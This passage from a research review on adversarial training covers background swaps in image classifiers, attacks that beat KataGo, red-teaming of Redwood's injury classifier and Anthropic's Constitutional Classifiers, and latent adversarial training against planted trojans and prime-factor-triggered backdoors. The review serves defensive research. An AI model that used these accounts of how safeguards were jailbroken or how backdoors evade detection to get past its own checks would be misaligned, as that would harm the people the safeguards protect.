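Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy by 22.3 points on next-class backgrounds. On random-class backgrounds, the gain was 17.3 points according to the paper's text, or 18.0 based on the figures in its table. The background gap almost disappeared, but accuracy on original pictures fell by 12.7 points because backgrounds are often useful evidence. Xiao and colleagues estimate that the ordinary classifier needed the background to label about 35% of the test pictures correctly.

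The third row shows a risk of training on misleading backgrounds. If every bird in training stands in front of a road, the classifier can learn that a road means "bird". The classifier in that row did well when the test used the same mismatches as training and badly on everything else, including original pictures. Misleading backgrounds therefore have to vary enough that they do not become a new clue.

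The last row weakens the case for training on random backgrounds. Training on four times as many original pictures gave about the same accuracy on next-class backgrounds as training on random backgrounds did, and slightly higher accuracy on random-class ones, with no loss on original pictures. The larger set still left a background gap of 14.3 points, so the classifier had become better at recognising objects generally but still relied on their surroundings.

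For the worst-case test, Xiao and colleagues looked for backgrounds that made the classifier output the background's class instead of the object's. They found at least one for 87.5% of the objects. Some backgrounds were much more harmful than others, and the worst insect background made a ResNet-50 output "insect" for 52% of non-insect objects. The attacker could only choose backgrounds from real photographs, so the result does not depend on specially designed pixel patterns.

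### Norm-bounded training and backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues also tried norm-bounded adversarial training and found that it did not reduce the background gap. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that this training can widen the gap.

Their theory concerns a model that multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results to predict a number. Core features determine the correct answer. Spurious features, such as a background, merely tend to occur with the core ones. If the features and the noise follow bell-shaped distributions, the average worst-case loss is

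**L(θ) = c₂ × σ² + (c₁ × σ + ε × ‖θ‖)²**

Here θ is the list of weights, σ² is the average squared error without an attack, and ε is the attacker's limit. The constants are c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. The attack therefore acts as a penalty on the size of the weights, ‖θ‖, which is the square root of the sum of their squares for an ℓ2 attack and the sum of their absolute values for an ℓ∞ attack.

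If a sofa's shape and a living-room background nearly always occur together, a model could put a weight of 1 on the shape, or 0.5 on each. Under an ℓ2 attack, the harm depends on the ℓ2 norm of the weights. Splitting the weight reduces this norm from 1 to √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71, so the attacker can do less harm and training favours using the background. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the harm depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 1 either way, so splitting brings no benefit. Using the background does help if its feature takes larger values than the shape, because a small weight on it then has a large effect.

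Moayeri and colleagues tested this prediction on 20 ImageNet classifiers with norm-bounded training, covering two sizes of ResNet, two norms and five limits for each norm. They compared these with two ordinary ResNets.

- On ImageNet-9, nine of the ten ℓ2 models had larger background gaps than the ordinary models, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models did. The most strongly trained ℓ2 version of ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds changed from same-class to random-class, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.
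- Waterbirds is a collection of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water. In training, 95% of the birds had matching backgrounds. All ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models lost more accuracy than the ordinary ones when the backgrounds did not match.
- On ObjectNet, whose photographs show household objects in unusual positions and places, the robust models lost more accuracy than their lower ImageNet scores would predict. They showed no such extra loss on ImageNet-C, where blur and noise affect object and background alike.

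The ℓ2 results fit the theory well, while the ℓ∞ results are close to an even split. The theory also assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs, but they are not separate in a photograph.

*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) reached a more favourable result with a different method. Its program outlines the object in an ImageNet photograph, and an image generator redraws everything else. For natural changes, the generator follows a written prompt, such as a request for a red or richly textured background. For adversarial changes, the program takes 30 gradient steps, adjusting the generator's internal numbers to raise the loss of an ordinary ResNet-50. The adversarial changes reduced that model's accuracy from 98.5% to 2.0%.

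Malik and colleagues then tested classifiers with norm-bounded training on both kinds of picture. Classifiers trained with a larger limit were more accurate on the adversarial backgrounds. Accuracy fell considerably on the natural ones, and the researchers conclude that the classifiers' robustness does not carry over to such changes.

The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. Moayeri and colleagues changed backgrounds without optimising their pixels, and *ObjectCompose* also found that norm-bounded training performed poorly on such changes. In *ObjectCompose*, this training helped only when a gradient search had optimised the background. Although the search changes the whole background, it may add fine patterns of the sort that norm-bounded training teaches a classifier to withstand. The search also targeted an ordinary ResNet-50, so its patterns may work less well on networks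 that use different features.

Neither paper tested these explanations. A direct test would search for the worst background separately for each robust classifier, first among real photographs and then with an image generator. So far, the evidence gives little reason to use norm-bounded training to improve recognition of objects in unusual contexts, such as a sofa on a glacier.

### Misleading backgrounds in self-supervised learning

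*Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (Ryali, Schwab and Morcos, 2021) comes closest to comparing random backgrounds with deliberately misleading ones. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabeled pictures. MoCo-v2, one of the methods used in the paper, trains the network to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same photograph and different features for other photographs. The two copies usually share a background, so the network can match them without relying much on the object.

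Ryali and colleagues tried three ways to prevent this:

- They replaced the background with plain grey.
- They replaced it with the background of another photograph.
- They gave the two copies different backgrounds and added a picture of another object on the same background as one of the copies. A network that matches pictures by their backgrounds will then wrongly match this one, and training penalises it for doing so. Ryali and colleagues call this method background swaps.

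They applied these changes to only some of the pictures, often between 10% and 30%. After the self-supervised training, they trained a simple classifier on the network's features, using labels but no altered backgrounds. The table gives the results for MoCo-v2.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-9, random-class backgrounds | ImageNet-9, next-class backgrounds | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
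| Standard | 67.7% | 70.7% | 67.0% | 11.1 points |
| Grey backgrounds | 69.1% | 76.3% | 73.0% | 7.7 points |
| Background swaps | 69.5% | 84.1% | 82.2% | 3.8 points |

Background swaps raised accuracy on next-class backgrounds by 15.2 points and improved ordinary accuracy too. In a separate comparison on ordinary ImageNet pictures, random backgrounds raised accuracy from 67.7% to 69.1%, and swaps raised it to 69.7%. Most of that gain came from random backgrounds, and misleading ones added the rest. However, the program chose the misleading backgrounds by a fixed rule, without searching for those that the current network handled worst.

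Ryali and colleagues found no such benefit on ordinary pictures when they trained with labels, as adversarial training does. Accuracy was 76.4% without altered backgrounds in training and at most 76.6% with them. It stayed close to 76% when they altered half of the pictures. When Xiao and colleagues replaced every background, accuracy fell by 12.7 points, so a developer can probably avoid most of that loss by keeping many original pictures in the training set.

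### Training aimed at known weaknesses

Some methods choose their training pictures to expose a weakness. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (Rothberg, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes training on "adversarial backgrounds", which are the original backgrounds with norm-bounded noise added. This is much narrower than searching for unusual scenes. The method uses standard projected gradient descent, but sets the noise limit to zero for pixels in the middle of the picture, where the object usually is.

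The researchers showed that such noise can fool a classifier. On nine photographs, it reduced Inception-v3's average confidence in the correct label from 71% to 0.02%, although the program left the area around each object unchanged. They then trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and measured their loss (lower is better).

| Training | Original pictures (loss × 100) | Noise everywhere (loss) | Noise around the edges (loss) |
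|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.44 | 54.00 | 2.96 |
| Noise everywhere | 40.49 | 2.34 | 0.52 |
| Noise around the edges | 21.09 | 45.37 | 0.23 |

Training with noise around the edges avoided the usual drop in performance on the original pictures, but it protected poorly against noise on the object itself. Rothberg and colleagues did not test the networks on new scenes. Their experiment shows that a classifier can learn to ignore noise in a familiar background, which is much easier than recognising an object in an unfamiliar one.

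Li, Togo and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcing Pre-trained Models Using Counterfactual Images*, trained classifiers on new scenes. They used LANCE, the caption-editing method of Prabhu and colleagues, to alter photographs of dog sleds, howler monkeys, seat belts and skis. They then adjusted only the last part of each classifier, which turns features into labels, and blended its new parameters with the old ones in a 30:70 ratio. For comparison, they adjusted other copies of the classifiers using standard image changes such as flips, crops and rotations.

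The fairest test used a separate set of difficult real photographs, because the edited training pictures came from the photographs in the other main test. A classifier scored a point if the correct label was among its top five guesses. The table shows scores averaged across the four classes.

| Network | No adjustment | Standard changes | Edited scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 78.0% | 82.1% |
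| DenseNet-121 | 79.2% | 80.6% | 81.8% |
| VGG-16 | 61.5% | 61.3% | 64.2% |

Edited scenes beat standard changes by 1 to 4 points on average, and did better in nine of the twelve combinations of network and class. This is encouraging for such a small adjustment, but four classes are too few to generalise from. The experiment also does not show that the edits had to target a weakness, because it did not compare them with randomly chosen edits.

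Some of the edited pictures may also be flawed. Malik and colleagues covered the backgrounds in both LANCE's pictures and the originals, and classifiers still did much worse on LANCE's. LANCE must therefore have altered some of the objects as well. A classifier trained on such pictures may learn to recognise distorted objects, or learn wrong labels.

### Reinforcement on incongruous questions

In ORIC, a test by Li and colleagues, models answer written questions about whether a certain object is in a photograph. In the hard cases, the correct answer conflicts with what one would expect from the scene. For example, GPT-5 missed a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none.

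Their first experiment used 50 ordinary questions about photographs. To make an incongruous version of each question, they kept the photograph and the correct answer but asked about a different object, one that made the answer surprising. They scored four models by F1, which combines how many of a model's "yes" or "no" answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing gives about 50. The models scored between 96 and 100 on the ordinary questions and between 58 and 61 on the incongruous ones.

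These figures are imprecise because they come from only 50 questions of each kind, and they probably overstate the problem. On the full test of 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs, GPT-5 scored 78.6 and Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, scored 79.6. GPT-5 still missed 29% of the objects that were present, partly because some were small, but it also found only 84% of the large ones, compared with 94% in an ordinary test.

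Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 incongruous questions about other photographs, using reinforcement learning:

1. The model writes eight answers to the same question.
2. The program gives each answer one point if it is correct and another if it follows the required format.
3. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary.
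4. It adjusts the model to make answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

If six of the eight answers are correct and all follow the format, the correct ones get +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. If all eight are correct, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore concentrates on questions the model sometimes gets wrong, and needs no attacker to find them.

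Training raised the F1 score on ORIC from 79.6 to 82.8 and the score on AMBER, a broader test of whether models describe pictures accurately, from 87.5 to 90.5. But most of the improvement on ORIC came from questions about absent objects, where accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.8%. For objects that were present but out of place, it rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%. The model had mainly learned not to report absent objects, which does little to help it recognize a sofa on a glacier. The main experiments also lack a comparison model trained in the same way on 600 ordinary questions, so the unusual contexts may not have caused the gain.

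A more recent paper, *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), searches generated scenes for the worst case. It uses CMA-ES, a gradient-free method that tries many settings and repeatedly moves towards the most damaging ones, with up to a million tries per search. The models had to outline objects, estimate the direction that surfaces face and locate the joints of a human body. In two tasks with chairs, the worst error was more than 270 times the median. For SAM 3D Body, a model that estimates body position, the search found an error of over a metre in the estimated joint positions. Some of the worst scenes looked difficult to people too, but others looked easy. Recent models can therefore have rare, severe failures that an average score would hide, though these tasks differ from naming an object in an unusual place.

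### How people do on the same scenes

People also find out-of-place objects harder to recognise, at least at a glance. In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) marked an object's position, showed the picture for a fifth of a second and asked people to type the object's name. The table gives accuracy on photographs and pasted pictures for the smallest and largest objects. It also includes CRTNet, a network the researchers designed to use context selectively.

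| Who or what names the object | Original photograph | Pasted into a fitting scene | Pasted into an unfitting scene | Very little background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, smallest objects | 56.0% | 18.8% | 5.9% | 10.1% |
| People, largest objects | 88.7% | 70.7% | 59.0% | 77.4% |
| CRTNet, largest objects | 92.9% | 87.7% | 66.4% | 83.0% |

For the largest objects, people's accuracy was almost 30 points lower in unfitting scenes than in the original photographs. Pasting the object into a fitting scene lowered accuracy by about 18 points, so the mismatch accounts for roughly the other 12. People did better with very little background than with a misleading one.

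Bomatter and colleagues also built scenes in a simulated home, where they could leave a mug floating in the air or put a microwave in the bathroom. Each kind of change made people less accurate at naming objects, and small objects were harder to name with both changes than with no background.

These results do not excuse models that fail when there is plenty of time to look. In Gairola and colleagues' study, people who listed what they saw named the main object in over 97% of strange scenes. The shorter viewing time in the results above probably explains much of the difference, although the pictures also differed.

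The results suggest that ignoring the background is the wrong goal. For the smallest objects, people were more than five times as accurate with the original background as with very little of it. A good classifier should use the background when the object is unclear and disregard it when the object is easy to recognize.

CRTNet attempts this through its design. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object together with its surroundings. It also estimates a confidence, p, in the first prediction, then combines them:

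**final prediction = p × (object alone) + (1 − p) × (object and surroundings)**

CRTNet learned this from ordinary photographs, with no unusual scenes in its training set. On the largest objects in unfitting scenes, its accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 55.0% for Faster R-CNN, a standard detector that Bomatter and colleagues adapted to the task. But CRTNet's accuracy was still about 17 points lower in unfitting scenes than with very little background. It was also given the object's location, an advantage ordinary classifiers don't have.

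### The case for varied data and better models

A rival view is that models trained on enough varied pictures will recognise objects anywhere, so they need no special training for unusual contexts. Xiao and colleagues give this view some support. As ImageNet classifiers improved, they became more robust to misleading backgrounds, and the background gap tended to shrink. Among five classifiers compared, the gap was 13.6 points for the least accurate and 7.8 for the most accurate. Xiao and colleagues infer that a classifier may become less sensitive to backgrounds without losing ordinary accuracy. Malik and colleagues similarly conclude that models trained on large collections with stable methods are more robust to background changes.

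This view is attractive in practice because the developer does not have to define an attack set, measure how unusual a scene is or check the labels of generated pictures. Better data also improves the model's performance on other tasks.

However, Xiao and colleagues found that better classifiers were also better at guessing the label from the background alone. Varying only the amount of training data for the same classes hardly changed the background gap. Classifiers trained on all of ImageNet had smaller gaps than those trained on the nine broad classes, but the researchers could not fully explain why.

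The *ObjectCompose* results allow a comparison between ImageNet classifiers and models trained on much larger collections of pictures and text, such as CLIP and EVA-CLIP. Each column averages the results of seven models.

| Background | ImageNet classifiers | CLIP | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.7% | 77.4% | 91.7% |
| Redrawn from a caption of the original | 91.1% | 71.5% | 84.0% |
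| Most harmful colour prompt | 83.4% | 59.1% | 80.6% |
| Most harmful texture prompt | 81.6% | 58.9% | 80.1% |
| Optimised against a ResNet-50 | 21.7% | 32.9% | 64.2% |

EVA-CLIP did far better than the ImageNet classifiers on the optimised backgrounds. But the backgrounds were optimised against one of those classifiers, and may have worked less well on EVA-CLIP because it is a different kind of model. On redrawn, coloured and textured backgrounds, EVA-CLIP lost 8 to 12 points and the ImageNet classifiers lost 7 to 16. CLIP lost more than either on colours and textures. Malik and colleagues also chose photographs that the ImageNet classifiers labelled correctly, so those classifiers started from an unusually high score, which probably exaggerated their losses. Large and varied training sets therefore helped less with the natural changes than the last row suggests.

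Newer models still have this weakness. Accuracy fell with distance for all 35 models that Bersch and colleagues tested, and a classifier that Gairola and colleagues built on DINOv3 lost 31 points in unusual scenes.

Broader tests of vision give mixed results. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) found that stronger models perceive pictures more consistently, which supports the rival view. It also found that models which missed the essential facts in a picture did badly on subtle details too. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested current models on 2,876 questions about pictures that people find easy to answer, ranging from reading text to visual tracking, and found that the models still have consistent weaknesses. The paper argues that such a test should establish that people can solve its questions without using model performance as a guide.

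Neither test isolates unusual contexts. Better models may be enough if the developer mainly needs good average accuracy, but their remaining weaknesses matter more if a single failure would do serious harm or an attacker can try many variants. Training on varied data makes bad cases rarer but doesn't involve searching for them.

### The missing comparison

No experiment described here trains one classifier on random contexts and another on worst-case contexts from the same set. Xiao and colleagues trained on random backgrounds and tested with the most harmful ones, but did not train on the most harmful ones. Ryali and colleagues compared random backgrounds with misleading ones chosen by a rule. The caption-editing and ORIC experiments used difficult scenes without a matching set of random ones.

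In a fair comparison, both classifiers would have the same network, objects, backgrounds and share of original photographs. For each object, the first classifier would train on one random background. The second would try ten and train on the one with the highest loss, as Engstrom and colleagues did with rotations. A third classifier could use the same amount of computation to train on more original photographs, which would test the varied-data view directly.

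The search would find many errors. The classifier trained on the larger version of ImageNet-9 mislabelled 24% of the objects on random-class backgrounds. If errors on different backgrounds were independent, trying ten backgrounds for an object would produce at least one error 94% of the time. The true figure must be lower because some objects are harder to classify than others, whatever the background. Making and testing pasted backgrounds also takes little computation.

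All three classifiers would need tests on new objects and backgrounds, chosen both at random and for the worst case, and on real photographs such as those in ObjectNet. In natural-transformation training, worst-case search helped a great deal at the worst camera angles but only a little on ordinary pictures. The same might be true for unusual contexts.

Worst-case training could do worse than random training for two reasons. The search might keep returning the same few harmful backgrounds, and the classifier could then learn those backgrounds instead of the objects, much as a classifier learned the next-class rule in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. The search would also favour mislabelled pictures. The experiment would therefore have to limit how often each background appears and check the labels of both the original stock and the pictures the search selects.

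## Does training settle against an attacker with many options? Evidence from games and language models

If adversarial training were run on unusual contexts, the attacker would find some scenes the classifier gets wrong in each round, and the classifier would learn to handle them. After enough rounds, the attacker might find no more failures, or training might fix only the failures already found and leave others. None of the experiments on contexts ran long enough to tell, but researchers have repeated attack and training many times in the board game Go and with language models.

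Beating the attackers used in training is a weak test, because the model has learned to beat those attackers. A better test is to freeze the finished model and train a new attacker against it. If the new attacker can't find failures with reasonable effort, training has, for practical purposes, settled.

### Go, where the rules define the attack set

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker's options are exactly the legal moves, and the rules decide who has won, so nobody has to guess what the attacker may do or check whether a change has made the label wrong. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives two more reasons to expect robustness here. Go programs already play far better than people, and since the game is itself a contest, robustness need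 not reduce ordinary skill.

Even so, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presented an attacker that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounding the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger and loses the whole ring. People can easily learn to avoid this "cyclic attack".

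The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot see its parameters or compute gradients through it. The attacker trains by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. This training is the inner search, but for the worst strategy KataGo could face instead of the worst picture.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences:

- **Hand-picked positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent.
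- **Repeated rounds.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.
- **A different network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

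The first two defences worked well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against each finished program. In the table, "visits" measures how much the defending program searches before each move. KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits, while the transformer needs about 32,768 to match top human players.

| Defence | New attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
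|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, continued from earlier rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from an early version of the original attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
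| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The attacker needed only 6% of the computation used to train KataGo. The developer then added positions from this attack and the newer cyclic one to KataGo's training, which led to the May 2024 version. Another cyclic attacker beat that version too.

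The hand-picked positions may have failed because they made up so little of the training. That does not explain the nine-round result, where almost a fifth of the games were against an attacker. The 81% attacker in the table used less than 5% of the computation that went into the program it beat.

The nine rounds improved KataGo's defences. Each version could usually beat all the earlier attackers, provided it had at least 16 visits, and each attacker could usually beat the earlier versions of KataGo. The two sides were therefore not just cycling, with KataGo forgetting old defences as it learned new ones. Attackers also took more computation to train. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, even after 1,401 GPU-days of training. The original attacker had quickly learned to win at high visit counts. But the attacker carried forward from earlier rounds still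 won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

Most of the successful attacks used the same trick but varied the size and position of the ring or the stones inside it. A person who understands why the ring is in danger can handle all of these. KataGo seems to have learned particular shapes instead of the general rule, so each new shape needed new training. A precise list of legal moves doesn't solve this problem, because there are far too many possible games to train on them all, and the program must generalise from the ones it has seen.

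The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself. The copies share its weaknesses and so rarely exploit them.

### A text classifier that should never miss an injury

Text gives an attacker even more freedom, and no fixed rules determine the correct label. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) studies a system at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The system receives three sentences of a story and adds a fourth, which must not introduce an injury to any character. A language model writes possible fourth sentences, and a classifier blocks those it labels as introducing an injury.

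The attacker may write any three sentences and any continuation. An attack succeeds if people agree that the continuation introduces an injury but the classifier lets it through. Like the bird-or-bicycle contest, this threat model has no original input and relies on human judges. Unlike the contest, it came with a way to search for training examples, since the researchers paid contractors to attack the classifier. They trained it on three kinds of attack in turn:

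1. Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, checking the classifier's score as they went.
2. A language model, GPT-3, paraphrased the successful attacks, and the program kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. This added 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors wrote another 4,904 examples with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements.

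People labelled the examples from all three rounds. The tool in the third round gives a human attacker some of the help that gradients give a program. Ziegler and colleagues measured the average time contractors needed to find one successful attack.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

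Training roughly doubled the effort needed for an attack. It also protected the final classifier against most attacks made for earlier versions. Attacks made for the final classifier worked nearly as well on those earlier versions. As in Go, later rounds of training fixed some old failures and created few new ones, but left other failures that had been present from the start.

Adversarial training did not noticeably change accuracy on ordinary examples. In a test of about 100,000 of them, the classifier missed two of the 2,447 injuries both before and after the training. Someone checking random examples would find a missed injury about once in every 50,000, while a contractor with the tool could write one in under half an hour. These low error rates depend on a very cautious threshold. The final classifier blocked anything it rated more than 0.18% likely to be injurious, and so rejected about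 a quarter of the harmless examples. Raters still judged the filtered stories to be about as good as the unfiltered ones.

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Daniel Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022) later wrote that the tone of Redwood's first announcement had been too positive and that the classifier was not robust. After the paper came out, a colleague took about 40 minutes with the tool to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and the character dies instantly. The classifier gave this continuation a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

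The post offers several explanations. The contractors had tried to push the classifier's score as low as possible, which led them to write borderline cases, such as a remark hinting at an earlier killing. As a result, the training data contained few blatant injuries that the classifier had missed. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks instead of getting better at spotting injuries. Many contractors reused the same few tactics, and the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. More frequent updates would have blocked those tactics sooner and forced the contractors to try others.

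The classifier was also small, with 304 million parameters, and did not fully learn even the attacks it trained on. At the usual 50% threshold, it would have let through more than 99% of the tool-assisted attacks held out from training, most of which were injurious. The post therefore does not treat the project as proof that adversarial training fails. The project does show that a modest number of human attacks and a few rounds of training are not enough.

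A doubling of the time an attack takes is also small compared with what a high-stakes system needs. Training would have to double that time about twelve more times to raise it from 26 minutes to a working year of about 2,000 hours, and later doublings may well be harder.

### Whether larger models learn more from each round

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how these results change with model size. They trained language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters as classifiers, for tasks such as spotting spam or judging whether a film review is positive. The attacker may add a short string to the end of the input, and a program searches for one that causes an error. The added string should not change the correct label. The design of two of the six tasks guarantees this, and the researchers checked a sample by hand in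 the other four.

Size alone was an unreliable defence. On the spam task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Adversarial training worked much more reliably. In each round, the program attacked 200 examples, added them to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and more training brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computation, because each round took more.

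Howe and colleagues then changed the attack to see what the models had learned:

- Against a different and weaker search method, protection carried over at every size.
- When the string came 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, the larger models kept most of their protection. The smaller ones improved more slowly, and some stopped improving.
- When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

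A string at the beginning of an email is as irrelevant to whether it is spam as one at the end. The largest models had generalised further than the small ones, but they had not learned to ignore irrelevant text wherever it appears. Transfer weakened as the attack moved further from the training set, which resembles KataGo's trouble with new ring shapes.

They also compared the costs of attack and defence. Suppose a developer spends an amount D of computation on adversarial training, and the attacker then needs an amount A to succeed on 2% of inputs. For a model of a given size, the results roughly follow

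**A = c × D^k**

where c and k are constants. In the spam results, k was below 1 at every size, so doubling the spending on defence forced the attacker to spend less than twice as much. If k were 0.5, for example, a developer who spent 100 times as much would raise the attacker's costs only tenfold. On this measure, attackers gain whenever both sides increase their spending at the same rate.

However, the whole curve shifted in the defender's favour as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates from models far smaller than the best current ones, and it assumes that attackers keep using the same kind of attack. The balance was worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

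### Threat models in written rules

A developer who wants to stop a language model from helping someone build a chemical weapon cannot list every form the request might take, but can describe the forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used such a description to create training data for a safeguard at Anthropic:

1. The developer writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
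2. A language model writes questions and answers for each item on the list.
3. Programs translate and rephrase the examples, and a language model adds new attacks based on descriptions of known ones.
4. The developer trains two classifiers on the results. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

The rules supply most of the labels, much as a simulator labels the objects it draws. They also help limit false alarms by including harmless examples close to the boundary. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) goes further with a constitution that sets out both sides of every boundary before any training data exists, so a rule against a harmful use also protects related journalism, legal discussion and support for victims.

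Written rules mainly describe what the attacker wants, with much less detail on how the attacker may go about it. The methods in the attack set still come from the translations, paraphrases and known attacks in the third step, so they have the same weakness as any hand-written list.

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version by offering people up to $15,000 to break it. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody found one approach that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. But this version also refused many harmless requests. In automated tests, a later version refused more than 95% of attacks held back from training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

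A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported that further testing had broken this type of defence. They replaced the separate checks with one classifier that reads the answer together with the question. To save computation, another version screens every exchange with a lightweight classifier and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The table counts the serious failures that paid testers found. A failure is serious if one attack produces detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

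| System | Testers' queries | Serious failures | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheap screening, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The failure rate halved, but the counts are small. Testers of the single classifier found two failures and would have found about four at the old rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two newer systems together give somewhat stronger evidence. Experts outside the paid programme still broke the screening system completely, using automated tools and considerable effort.

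The final version also uses the guarded model's internal activations to help detect harmful content. It flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of testing nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. It had the lowest rate of serious failures of the systems tested. Cunningham and colleagues still say that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers usually adapt.

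These results look much better than Redwood's, partly because the attacker has a harder goal. One missed injury counted as a failure of Redwood's classifier, whereas an attacker here needs a method that reliably works on most of a set of difficult questions. Sharma and colleagues argue that this goal matches the real danger, because a non-expert cannot check the answers and would need help with many steps. If that is right, a defence can be useful even if it still makes errors. The argument does not apply to systems where a single mistake would be a disaster.

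### Attacking the model's internal state

Sometimes the developer knows what behaviour to prevent but cannot produce the input that would cause it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the extreme example of a model that behaves well in every test and misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of a certain large number. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but finding them from their product can be impractical. The developer could not write that input, so ordinary adversarial training could not include it.

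Latent adversarial training avoids the need to write it. As a language model or classifier processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. The method leaves the input alone and changes these numbers. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into early layers f and later layers g, and train it with the objective

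**min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]**

Here δ is the change to the activations, and projected gradient descent searches for the worst one. In the prime-number example, some change to the activations might have the same effect as seeing the factors. Activations vary smoothly, so the search can follow a gradient, which it cannot do directly with words. Casper and colleagues use changes to the activations as a stand-in for inputs that nobody has thought of. They do not expect real attackers to change the activations directly.

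They tested latent training on images and text. On ImageNet, they used 18 attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' collection, none of which appeared in training. Latent training produced all of the best trade-offs between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. Ordinary norm-bounded training often made the classifier weaker against these attacks. On Redwood's injury data, latent training was only slightly better than a version that altered the model's numerical representation of the input words.

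Casper and colleagues also planted trojans, hidden triggers that make a model produce a particular wrong output, and tried to remove them without using the triggers. Latent training usually worked better than the alternative, but it did worse on one text collection. In some settings, both methods entrenched a trojan further, and a developer who did not know about the trojan could not have noticed this.

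The hardest part is choosing ε. People can see that a slightly altered photograph still shows a cat, but they cannot check altered activations by eye, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a change is hard to interpret or to choose on principle. They keep each activation within the range seen in the current batch of examples, which excludes some but not all meaningless states. Results also depend on which layer the program alters. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which includes latent training as a comparison, altered four places in the network and limited the length of δ to 6.0, but we cannot tell from that limit which situations the training covers.

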